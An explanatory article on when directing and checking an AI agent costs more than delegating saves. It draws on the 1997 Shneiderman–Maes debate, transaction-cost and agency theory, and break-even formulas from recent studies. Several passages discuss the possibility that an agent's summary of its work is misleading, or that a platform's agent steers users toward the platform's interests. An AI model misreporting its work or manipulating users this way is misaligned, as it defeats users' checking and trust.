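# When directing an AI agent costs more than delegating saves

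## Background: what it costs to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, with some freedom over how it does so. A coding agent, for instance, searches files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output, and repeats this until the task looks finished. Handing it a task saves a person the labour of those steps, but somebody has to tell the agent what to do and then check whether it did it. The labour saved may easily outweigh this extra work for a large task, but that is much less obvious for a small one.

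Suppose a developer wants the date on one page of a company website to read "5 December" instead of "12/5". She asks a coding agent to change it. The agent searches the project, finds a function that formats dates, and asks permission to run a command. She reads the command and allows it, and two more requests follow. A few minutes later the agent reports success. The page looks right, but changing the function has also changed the dates on invoices, which should have stayed as they were. She explains this, the agent tries again, and she rechecks both the page and the invoices. By now she suspects that it would have been quicker to open the file and change one line herself.

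*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) begins with a Reddit user who watched over most of an agent's actions and found that the process took "several times longer than just doing it myself". One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and people tend to post when something has annoyed them.

### Delegating, and taking back control

Delegation means giving an agent a task and some discretion over how to do it. A developer who runs a search-and-replace command has automated a step but not delegated it, because the command leaves nothing to decide. In the date example, she left open which code to change, and the agent's choice altered the invoices.

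Agents are given varying amounts of discretion. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish "atomic execution", where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, where it may break up the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis compares agents with subordinates and outside suppliers, and argues that a manager who delegates the execution of a task remains accountable for it. If the invoices go out wrong, customers will complain to the company, and the company will go to the developer.

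Taking back control means interrupting the agent, finishing the task by hand, or no longer delegating that kind of task. In some coding agents, interrupting takes only one keystroke, and the user can then redirect the work. Finishing by hand wastes the effort of explaining the task. A user who stops delegating a kind of task also loses the savings on every later one the agent would have done well.

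### The five costs

It helps to have separate names for the things the developer spent her time on.

- Briefing cost is the time and effort spent explaining the task, its context and its limits to the agent. Her first sentence was cheap, and it was too short, because it left out the invoices.
- Supervision cost is the time and attention spent on watching, approving and answering the agent while it works. Here it came mostly from approval prompts, which are requests that the user allow one specific action before the agent takes it.
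- Checking cost is the time and effort spent finding out whether the finished work is right. She looked at two pages, twice.
- Repair cost is the time and effort spent correcting, undoing or redoing the agent's work, in this case the second explanation and the second attempt.
- Residual loss is the expected harm from errors that remain after all supervision and checking. Suppose the function also writes dates into a weekly file that an accounting program reads. The developer has not thought of that file, and if the program misreads the new format, someone will pay for it later.

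Reducing one of these costs can increase another, so a saving on one means little by itself. A longer briefing would have avoided the repair. Skipping the check would have saved a minute but turned the invoices into residual loss. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, thinks the key skill in using them is confidently instructing them and then confidently verifying that they made the change correctly, that is, briefing and checking. He adds that reading every line is only one way to verify a change. For the dates, an automatic comparison of the invoices before and after would have been enough, although somebody would have had to write it.

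Delegating reaches its break-even point when the five costs together equal the cost of doing the task by hand. Tomašev and colleagues use "delegation overhead" for the combined cost of negotiating, drawing up the agreement, verifying the result and reasoning about all this. From it they infer a similar threshold, a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable tasks with little at stake are better done directly. They do not say where the floor lies, and it presumably varies with the agent, the task and the person. The date change looks close to it, in part because a briefing does not shrink in proportion to the task. The developer has to mention the invoices whether the change runs to one line or two hundred.

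Spinellis thinks agents are cheap and effective enough to tempt people into delegating "tasks that weren't worth doing in the first place". For such tasks, the usual comparison with doing the work by hand overstates the savings, because nobody would have done the work without the agent.

### The 1997 debate

The question is older than today's agents. Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated it publicly in 1997, first in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and then in March at CHI 97 in Atlanta, a large conference on human–computer interaction. Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation. Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for interface agents, programs that act on the user's behalf. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes,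 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Direct manipulation, a term Shneiderman coined in 1982, means doing the work oneself through a program's controls. The user points at visible objects, sees the effect of each action almost at once and can reverse it. One of his demonstrations plotted 4,700 young offenders by their age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The plot showed that many cases had exceeded the 25-day limit. It also showed odd lines of points that looked like a bug. Clicking on them revealed cases from one county, all brought in by police raids on the same day and on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate patterns like that. On this view, a person who has an agent examine the data misses whatever they would have noticed by examining it themselves.

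Shneiderman's larger worry was about control and responsibility. He thought that users want to feel they did the job themselves, and that they take responsibility for results when they can predict what their actions will do. He also questioned how well users could brief an agent. In his position statement for the Atlanta panel, published in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he doubted that software could easily work out a user's intentions or that "vague statements of goals" would usually be effective. He warned that people disengage automation whose behaviour they cannot predict, even when it might have helped them, and cited cockpits and nuclear control rooms as examples. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics.

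Maes argued for agents because computer users were overloaded. Computers now connected people to a vast, unstructured network that changed all the time, most new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She argued that at some point a person has to delegate, even with a better interface. She would not fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. On her account, an agent mainly frees users' attention for other things.

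She acknowledged that people who leave car repairs to a mechanic never learn about cars and give up control over the details. In 1995, in a remark that Elon University has collected, she had already said that any task given to someone else "will never be done quite the way you want". She did not mind, as long as the job got done in "a more-or-less satisfactory way" and saved her a lot of time.

Those are two large provisos, and Maes worked on applications where they were fairly easy to meet. Her group's Kasbah system let agents buy and sell second-hand goods for their users. A user with a CD to sell could tell the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold the price until near the end. Those four short instructions were all the agent needed, and at worst a bad negotiation would lose the user a few dollars or leave the CD unsold. When someone in the audience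 raised medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had deliberately kept to problems where an error does not do much harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than its billing suggested. Maes described agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and said that users must be able to understand an agent, control it and bypass it. Shneiderman remarked that he could have written her closing slide. She attributed much of their disagreement to the fact that he studied professionals working with well-organised data, while she studied untrained people on the Web. This seems largely right, but it doesn't answer his point about supervision, which matters more as errors become more serious. He also asked the field to stop arguing about which systems felt friendlier and to measure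 real users doing real tasks. Neither of them had figures comparing the time an agent saves with the time spent using it.

An accident at the Atlanta debate illustrates the problem. Maes had teased Shneiderman that his autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, used that camera to photograph the event, and almost all of the pictures came out blurred. By the time Shneiderman went through the slides, it was too late to fix them. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was often a poster behind the speakers, and Wexelblat did not know this. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for giving poor instructions, partly Wexelblat as the user, and perhaps also the manufacturer for a design that gave no feedback.

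Some researchers looked for a middle way in the mixed-initiative interface, a system in which either the person or the software can take the next step. In *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz (1999) made the software's uncertainty about what the user wants central to deciding which should act.

### What differs now

The press release for the Atlanta debate, CHI 97's *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), defined agents as programs that "accept high level instructions and act autonomously over indefinite lengths of time", but conceded that successful examples were very rare. The definition fits the products of 2026 much better than those of 1997. In *Intelligent Software* (1995), Maes wrote that commercial agents typically just followed rules that the user had specified, such as forwarding every e-mail containing the word "meeting" to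 an assistant. A user who writes such a rule can work out what it will do, even if the rule is a bad one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) treats agents built on language models as a renewed form of the interface agent. The two are similar, but users leave more undecided when they instruct the newer agents.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, uses the instruction "fix the failing tests" as an example. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It chooses each step based on the previous one and can chain dozens together. The documentation advises users to give context and direction and to leave the choice of files and commands to the agent. While the agent works, the user can watch, redirect it or, in the words of Anthropic's definition of agentic coding, "step away".

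A user who delegates a task to an AI agent hands over discretion as well as labour. Mittal and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because an instruction in everyday language never spells out exactly how to do the task. They include in that discretion how the agent reports its actions and outcomes. This complicates checking, since the easiest thing to check is the agent's summary, which is itself part of the delegated work.

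The finished work also doesn't show everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical moment when a coding agent stops midway through a task to ask permission to run a command. The command might delete data, and reading a file might expose a password. Neither would leave a trace in the resulting code, so even a careful review of it would miss both. Some actions are also hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can go back, but Anthropic's documentation warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases. Unlike the Kasbah agent, which could not sell below $9, a coding agent with terminal access has no comparable limit on the damage it can do unless someone sets one.

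*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) compares the developer's new role with that of people who supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Those machines largely carried out goals or instructions that a person had specified, whereas a coding agent decides more of how to reach the goal. Spinellis notes that an agent can make thousands of changes before a person would complete one, and that its results can be convincing but subtly wrong. People have had much less practice recognising fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise than recognising inexperience or evasion in a colleague.

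### Two ways to overspend

Delegating can leave a person worse off in two opposite ways. They can supervise more than the task is worth, as when the developer reads every command, follows every step and inspects every changed line for a task as small as a date on a web page. Or they can supervise so little that the harm from errors outweighs what delegating saved, as when she approves everything unread and the accounting program misreads its dates for a month.

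How much supervision an agent needs depends on the task. Approving a command without reading it is reasonable if the worst result is a badly formatted page that the user can restore in seconds, but reckless if the command touches a customer database. Spinellis advises delegating work that is bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks, which in effect means choosing tasks that need only light supervision.

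Too much supervision is easier to notice than too little because it feels tedious, although the person can only guess how long the task would have taken by hand. Supervising too little seems efficient until an error surfaces, sometimes late or in front of somebody else. People will therefore probably try to avoid the tedium and drift towards supervising too little. A single bad surprise could then send them back to reading everything, or to doing that kind of task themselves.

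## Why instructing and supervising an agent counts as a transaction cost

A developer deciding whether to change a date herself or have an agent do it faces a small version of a company's choice between making a part and buying it from a supplier. Economists explain that choice largely by transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, as distinct from the cost of the work itself. Briefing an agent, watching it and checking its output fit that description fairly well.

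### Why companies exist

The idea goes back to *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937). Economists of the time described an economy in which prices coordinate production without anyone in charge. Inside a company, though, a workman moves from one department to another because his boss orders him to. Coase asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production.

Coase argued that using the market has a cost. A buyer must find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Long-term contracts are also difficult because the buyer cannot foresee exactly what he will want, so he would rather describe the service in general terms and settle the details later. An employment contract lets him do this, because the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits and the employer decides what to ask for as needs arise.

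Giving directions also has a cost; otherwise, one company would produce everything. As a manager takes on more transactions, each additional one may cost more to organise, and mistakes become more likely. A company therefore tends to grow until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market. Coase expected both the costs and the mistakes to increase when the transactions are unlike one another, and this seems plausible for someone running several agents on unrelated jobs at once.

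For a single user, doing a task herself corresponds to "make" and delegating it to an agent corresponds to "buy". The match is loose because she can redirect the agent halfway through, as an employer can redirect an employee, so a prompt resembles both a purchase order and a first instruction to a new hire. Either way, she has to put her wishes into words, which she could skip if she did the task herself.

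### What decides between making and buying

Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea into a theory that makes predictions. He began with two assumptions about people. One is bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for behaviour that is "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". Nobody can foresee and write down every contingency, so all complex contracts are incomplete. The other is opportunism, which Williamson (1979) defined in *Transaction-Cost Economics* as "self-interest seeking with guile". A supplier may exploit a gap in the contract or mislead the buyer about what happened.

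How much trouble this causes depends on three attributes of the transaction.

- Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses its value outside one particular relationship or use. The investment may be a machine, but it can also be know-how. Williamson borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a factory in Hungary run an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. An identical machine worked well in Germany, but for a whole year the Hungarian one did not produce a single flawless bulb.
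- Uncertainty covers the disturbances that may force the parties to change their plans.
- Frequency is how often the transaction recurs.

A company will usually buy standard goods, because it can easily switch suppliers. It is more likely to make the thing itself when the investment is specific to one trading relationship and surprises are likely, because then each side depends on the other and they may haggle over every change of plan. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson (2009) counted more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost theory by 2006 and called them broadly corroborative. These tests covered how people organise work with other people, so they make it plausible that the theory extends to AI agents but don't directly support that claim.

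In the date example, the prompt was the incomplete contract, since it specified the page but left out the invoices. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) also treats a written specification as the contract that governs a coding agent. Farrag adds that the same prompt can produce code that works differently on each run, an uncertainty that human suppliers rarely cause to the same degree. A gap in the specification may therefore do no harm in one run and cause a fault in the next.

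Suppose the developer now writes two pages on how her company handles dates, so that the agent gets them right in future. That is a specific investment, since the notes are worthless to anyone outside the company. But they are specific to the project more than to the agent, so if they are in plain text, as reusable instruction files are, she can give them to a competing product. Her feel for how one agent interprets her wording is harder to transfer. A third party can also reduce the value of such an investment. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a platform, such as an online shop, that can block agents from operating its customers' accounts. If the platform has an unconditional veto, users and agent providers may invest too little in designing workflows, because they expect the platform to capture part of the return.

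### The cost of acting through somebody else

Coase and Williamson explain why it costs something to draw up an agreement and adapt it. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) looked at what happens when somebody else makes decisions on one's behalf. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority". Their main case was the owners of a company and its managers. They defined agency cost as a sum:

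$$\text{agency cost} = \text{monitoring} + \text{bonding} + \text{residual loss}$$

Monitoring is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. Jensen and Meckling included budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. For a user of an AI agent, monitoring therefore includes the time spent setting permissions and most of the supervision and checking.

Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad behaviour. An AI agent does something similar when it tests its own code or logs its actions. But the user pays the fees for this work and waits while it is done. She also has to give the agent her attention when it stops to ask permission.

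Residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served her best. It includes harm from errors, but also the loss when, for example, a web page has no errors but isn't laid out the way she would have done it. Maes was willing to accept a good deal of this kind of loss.

Jensen and Meckling defined residual loss as what remains after the principal and the agent have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile, so they did not expect anyone to drive it to zero. An error in an agent's work therefore does not necessarily mean that the user supervised it badly, because catching that kind of error every time might have cost more than the error did.

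### Which tasks should stay in human hands

If the analogy holds, people should keep the tasks that depend on context they have never written down, that are likely to bring surprises, and whose results are hard to verify. Renaming 300 files according to a stated pattern requires almost no context, and anyone can see whether it worked. Replying to an angry client of ten years depends on things the user knows about the client but could not easily list, and by the time she has explained them, she has done much of the work of writing the reply.

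Frequency is harder to carry over to AI agents. Williamson argued that specialised arrangements are easier to justify for recurring transactions, because the set-up cost is spread over many of them. For a company, this often favours bringing work in-house, since making a part may require a new plant. For a user, it probably favours delegation, because she can already do the task by hand but would have to set up the delegation. A report she produces every week is therefore a better candidate for an agent than one she will write once.

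Peter Klein (2006), in *The Treatment of Frequency in Transaction Cost Economics*, distinguishes at least three meanings of frequency in this literature, not all of them compatible. One is repeated dealing between the same partners, where concern for reputation may be enough to restrain opportunism. The company that sells an agent has a reputation to protect, but it is less clear that this restrains the agent in any single task.

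Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, add responsibility to the list. They argue that agents lower the cost of assembling work from outside components, but that organisations will keep work in-house when its results are costly to verify or responsibility for it cannot be passed on. A firm might hand document extraction to an outside service but keep the sign-off on an audit. The theory may therefore predict that a single job will be split, with the agent preparing the material and a person approving it. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their seven theoretical propositions with cases from fields such as law and medicine, but do not test them.

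Hydari and Muzaffar also describe a cost that builds up with repeated delegation. Prompts gradually accumulate decision rules, such as when to escalate an insurance claim, that have no owner, version history or test record. They call the work of eventually sorting out these rules "rule debt".

Williamson himself conceded that one can explain any arrangement after the fact by citing some transaction cost. If a user does a task by hand, one can say that the transaction costs of delegating it were too high, and if she delegates it, that they were low enough. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone measures those costs separately from her choice.

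He also insisted that a transaction cost matters only if it differs between the alternatives. The developer would have had to think about the invoices and look at the page afterwards even if she had edited the code herself, so a fair comparison counts that work on both sides. Delegation adds the explaining and any extra checking she needs because she did not do the work.

### A formula for contextual transaction cost

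In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) tried to put numbers on a cost of this type. Liu studies groups of AI agents that divide up a task, for instance a planner, a solver and a reviewer. Each has to pass on what it has learned, and some of it gets lost or distorted. Contextual transaction cost is "the cost of making task context usable across boundaries". For a single event, such as one agent sending its notes to another, the formula is, in simplified notation:

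$$\text{cost of one event} = w_1 T + w_2 H + w_3 C + w_4 D + w_5 V + w_6 G$$

Each *w* is a weight that sets how much the term after it counts.

- *T* is the burden of tokens and latency, that is, the amount of text the models process and the time this takes.
- *H* is a handoff from one agent to another.
- *C* is compression loss, the detail that disappears when an agent summarises.
- *D* is semantic drift, a gradual change in what the task is taken to mean.
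- *V* is the burden of verifying claims and results.
- *G* is the cost of governance, such as managing permissions.

The cost of a run is the total across all its events. Dividing the work among several agents is worthwhile only if the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity and verification exceed this cost plus computing and governance risk.

Liu estimated the cost in two ways. The first was a simulation of 8,000 invented tasks, each run under seven ways of organising the agents. Average efficiency was 18.2 in the quarter of cases with the lowest contextual transaction cost, 19.5 in the second quarter, 8.7 in the third and 1.6 in the fourth. Some coordination seems to help, but a lot of it seems to lower efficiency sharply. Part of the drop is built into the measure, though, because Liu divides quality and success by a total that includes contextual transaction cost.

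The second was a set of 80 runs with real language models, on software repair, legal review and two kinds of work with long documents. Among the commercial models, a single agent scored 92.0 for quality, with a coordination cost index of 0.93. Agents that shared a common memory scored 94.1, but their index was about ten times higher, at 9.79. With only twelve runs in each of those groups, the quality difference could easily be chance. The gap in the cost index is more convincing, although Liu's article does not give the weights used to calculate it.

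Nobody has yet used this formula to measure what matters most to a user, the time she spends instructing and supervising the agent. The runs had no human users, so the index includes no user time. A single agent counts as zero handoffs, even though somebody had to hand it the task. The formula's terms still apply quite naturally to a user and her agent. For example, the developer lost the invoices in compression when she reduced everything she knew about her company's dates to one sentence. To estimate her transaction costs, a researcher would have to time her writing, reading and correcting, and then decide how to weigh a minute of her attention against a minute of waiting.

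### Where the analogy strains

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents get no utility from money, so users can't motivate them with pay as employers do. An owner can give a manager shares and then watch him a little less, but the user of an agent has to rely on instructions, restrictions and checks, or on the training that the provider has already done. Some formal models do give the agent a payoff. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), which weighs payments against the cost of inspection, the agent's utility is its payment minus the cost of doing the work. That payoff makes more sense for the company selling the service than for the agent itself.

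An AI agent cannot be held liable for its mistakes, so the threat of being sued for negligence doesn't make it more careful, as it does a human contractor. If the agent corrupts a user's invoices, she may have a claim against its provider, depending on the contract and the law. She is still responsible for work she has much less control over, which strengthens the case for counting supervision as a cost of delegating.

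Whether agents are opportunistic is disputed. Liu holds that motivation, trust and moral accountability do not sustain AI agents' behaviour as they do people's, and that the main costs lie in transferring context. Shahidi and colleagues hold that the problem of getting an AI system to act on its user's preferences includes the old economic problem of a self-interested agent who shirks. They also note that a platform's own agent may steer users towards what benefits the platform. The opportunism would then be the company's, but it would still harm the user.

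Even without opportunism, bounded rationality on both sides is enough to make briefing, checking and repair necessary. Williamson thought that without opportunism the gaps in a contract "could be faultlessly filled" as events unfolded, because both sides could simply promise to behave responsibly. Such a promise would not have protected the developer. Her agent could have changed the invoices without any opportunism, because it lacked the information that they should stay as they were.

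Opportunism would make the checking harder, though. A user can ask an honest but fallible agent where it is unsure and look there first. If the agent's reports may be misleading, she has to inspect the work itself, including the parts the agent described as finished. Since she often can't tell an honest mistake from deception, she may have to check thoroughly in either case.

### How agents can cut transaction costs and still create them

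In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Shahidi and colleagues seem to argue the reverse. They expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance are largely office work, and an agent may be able to do them for very little. It can request many quotes at once and haggle without tiring. In their example, an agent might start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

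Both claims can be true because they concern different pairs of parties. Someone looking for a summer flat on her own might phone eight landlords over two evenings. An AI agent can write to two hundred for her, so dealing with landlords takes her much less effort. But she now has to deal with the agent as well. She has to describe what she wants, decide how much of her money it may commit, and check that the flat exists before the deposit goes out.

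Whether she gains overall depends on which change is larger. Coase made this point about the telephone in a footnote, observing that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work within a company. Companies would shrink if the telephone cut market costs more, and grow if it cut organising costs more. The flat-hunter saves a lot because calling landlords was slow. The developer's date involved no such calls, so she took on the new cost without any saving of that kind.

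Lowering transaction costs for one side can also raise them for the other. Shahidi and colleagues mention job applications, where easily produced, customised cover letters may flood employers and make it more expensive to find the right candidate. Agents that deal with other agents will also need a way to agree on terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies language-model agents that negotiate their own contracts, on the grounds that agents cannot safely transact with just anyone.

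The cost of instructing and supervising an agent will probably fall as models improve, but perhaps not evenly. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two reasons an agent may get its user's preferences wrong. It may misunderstand what she said, or she may have been unable to say what she wanted. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, and can say so in one sentence. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light and a dozen other things, and may not know how she would trade them off. In a September 2025 draft of the chapter, they predicted that better models would shrink the first problem, while the second might persist. They also expected people's time to shift towards judgement, relationships and oversight, so some supervision would remain.

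An agent might help with the second problem too. It could notice that a buyer keeps returning to houses with large windows near a park and ask whether that is what she wants, but she would still have to look at a fair number of houses first.

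## The break-even point between doing the task and delegating it

To find out whether a task is worth delegating, a user has to measure the five costs of delegating in the same unit as the work it saves. Minutes of her own time are a convenient unit because most of the costs are her time.

### An inequality in minutes

The inequality below is a simplification made for this reference, not a published result. It uses seven quantities.

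- *H* is the time the user would need to do the task herself.
- *B*, *S* and *R* are the minutes she spends on briefing, supervision and checking.
- *w* is the chance that the agent delivers a usable result. If it doesn't, she does the task herself after all.
- *u* is the chance that an error gets past her, and *L* is the harm that error does, converted into minutes.

Delegating always costs her *B* + *S* + *R*. With probability 1 − *w* she also has to spend *H* on doing the task by hand, which is the repair cost. The residual loss is *uL* on average. Delegation pays when all of this comes to less than *H*:

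$$B + S + R + (1-w)H + uL < H$$

Subtracting (1 − *w*)*H* from both sides leaves a shorter version:

$$B + S + R + uL < wH$$

The left side is the price of delegating, and the right side is the labour she can expect to avoid.

Suppose a task would take a developer 60 minutes by hand. If she delegates it, she spends 6 minutes briefing the agent, 4 supervising it and 12 checking the result. The chance of a usable result is 70%, and there is a 2% chance of an unnoticed error that later takes up 300 minutes. Delegating therefore takes an expected 6 + 4 + 12 + (0.02 × 300) = 28 minutes and avoids an expected 0.70 × 60 = 42 minutes of work by hand, so it saves 14 minutes on average.

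When she delegates, she finishes in 22 minutes seven times out of ten, but the other three times she needs 82. If she has a deadline in 70 minutes, she might sensibly do the task herself, even though delegating is faster on average.

Another task takes 20 minutes to do, and delegating it requires 5 minutes of briefing, 2 of supervision and 5 of checking. The two probabilities are the same as before, and an unnoticed error would lose 100 minutes. The left side is 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 = 14 minutes and the right side is also 14, so this task is at the break-even point. It is a third as long as the first task, but its briefing is only a minute shorter.

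The terms also depend on one another. Suppose the developer cuts her checking of the 60-minute task from 12 minutes to 6, which raises the chance of an unnoticed error from 2% to 5%. The left side rises by 3 minutes, from 28 to 31, so she loses time by checking less. If the error would lose her only 30 minutes instead of 300, the same cut would save her about 5 minutes. The right amount of checking therefore depends heavily on *L*, which is probably the number she knows least about.

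The inequality is crude in other ways. A failed attempt often contains something she can use, so using the full *H* overstates the repair work. She also makes mistakes when she works by hand, so *u* should count only the additional errors that delegation lets through.

### Why a perfect agent can still waste time

If an agent always succeeds, *w* is 1 and *u* is 0, so delegation saves time when *B* + *S* + *R* is less than *H*. If that sum is 12 minutes, as in the second example, and the task takes 10 minutes by hand, the developer loses 2 minutes by delegating it, even to a flawless agent. If she knew the agent was flawless, she could skip the check and save 3 minutes, but she can't know that from a single result.

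Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, states the general rule. However good the model is, the time spent specifying the task, waiting and checking limits how much faster the work can go. Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. The 60-minute task involves 22 minutes of human work, so no improvement in the agent alone can make it more than 2.7 times faster. For the 20-minute task the limit is 1.7. (Lijo counts all waiting time. A user who does something else while the agent works can leave most of it out.)

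Inverted Passion's blog post *Why AI agents aren’t adopted widely* takes much the same view informally, defining the net value of delegation as the work avoided minus discovery, briefing, supervision, recovery and perceived risk. Discovery is a useful addition because users have to notice that an agent could do a task before they can brief one. The post argues that most personal tasks fail this test, while coding and other clear, repeatable work often passes, but it gives no measurements. Perceived risk, which may differ a lot from *uL*, is a better guide to whether people will delegate, though *uL* is a better guide to whether they should.

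Forward Future's *Why don’t people care about AI agents yet* also includes the set-up work of connecting tools and granting permissions. If that takes an hour, it adds 60 minutes to a one-time task, but just over a minute each time to a weekly task done for a year.

### Published versions of the comparison

A formula of nearly the same shape appears in an appendix to a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, imagined an expert who lets a model try a task, reviews the output and does the task herself if the output is not good enough. Her expected time is

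$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where *M* is the time the model takes. On their 220 public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. They set *w* to the share of cases in which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's.

For GPT-5, which needed about four and a half minutes per task, *w* was 39%, and by the formula the expert would have worked at 1.12 times her normal speed. For the older GPT-4o, *w* was 12.5%, and she would have worked at 0.87 times her normal speed. The break-even win rate is the total time the expert and the model spend on a delegated attempt, divided by *H*, or about 28%. Both models are well out of date, but the threshold depends mostly on how long experts take to review the work, and a better model doesn't automatically shorten the review.

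The formula has no briefing term, because the tasks came with complete instructions. It also has no equivalent of *uL*, and Patwardhan and colleagues warn that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. On the other hand, it counts a tie with the expert as a failure, although most people would happily use work as good as an expert's.

Assuming that the expert keeps trying until the model succeeds raises GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.39 but lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success and the same duration, so if the first attempt isn't expected to save time, later ones aren't either. In practice, a user can improve her instructions after a failure, which makes another attempt more worthwhile, but the failure is also some evidence that the agent handles this kind of task badly.

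One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* calls the comparison the "Equation of Agentic Work" and applies it to a later model, GPT-5.2, which tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time. For a seven-hour task with an hour of evaluation, the essay puts the average saving at three hours. The expected labour avoided is about five hours, or four after evaluation, so the estimate seems to leave about an hour for prompting and waiting. The essay contrasts this with a one-hour task that takes half an hour to check, where the agent would have to succeed more than half the time to save any time, even if prompting took none.

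### What an unnoticed error may cost

A user who cannot estimate *L* can instead calculate how large it would have to be to cancel the saving. This figure, which Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, is the time saved per task divided by the additional errors per task. In the 60-minute example, the developer saves 20 minutes before counting errors, and 2% of results contain an unnoticed error. Delegation is therefore worthwhile as long as the loss from such an error is less than 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. She may not know whether a wrong date on an invoice would lose 200 minutes or 400, but she can probably tell that the loss would be less than two working days.

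The method can also favor doing the task yourself. Lijo applied it to an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. One group using the model finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without it but gave wrong answers 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved is worth the extra errors only if a wrong answer does less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work, which is hard to believe when a client is paying for the advice.

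Lijo also models how long a worker should spend checking. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600, checking is worthwhile when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. The best check lasts about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, about 0.85% of the finished work still contains an error, because the worker checks less as the agent improves. A better agent therefore makes her faster but not more accurate, until it is so good that she should stop checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, and it holds only approximately if, for example, the worker stops at the first error she finds.

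A worker who follows this rule still needs to know the agent's error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, she would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few people will do this for their own tasks, so most decisions to delegate rest on a guess about *w* and *u*.

### Delegating and checking as one decision

Because a user chooses how carefully to check, *R* is not really a fixed price. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides at the same time whether to delegate and how hard to check. The worker picks *d*, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and *s*, the effort put into checking. Both run from 0 to 1. The chance that the task ends in success is

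$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

Here *p<sub>w</sub>* is the worker's chance of success by hand, *p<sub>a</sub>* is the AI's, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that checking with effort *s* reveals an error that is there. The three terms stand for three routes to success. The worker does the task and gets it right, or the AI does, or the AI gets it wrong and the worker notices and redoes it correctly. The expected cost is

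$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big[C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big]$$

Working by hand costs *C<sub>w</sub>*. Delegating costs *C<sub>a</sub>* for the AI's work and *C<sub>v</sub>*(*s*) for the checking, plus another *C<sub>w</sub>* if the worker finds an error and has to redo the task. The worker receives a benefit for success, suffers a loss for failure, and chooses *d* and *s* to maximize the benefit minus the loss and the cost.

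Workers differ in two abilities. Execution efficiency is how little effort they need to do the task by hand, and checking reliability is how many errors they find for a given effort. In the default example of Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Working by hand takes 5 × (1 − efficiency) units of effort, checking takes *s*, and the AI's work is free. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers were chosen to make the pattern easy to see.

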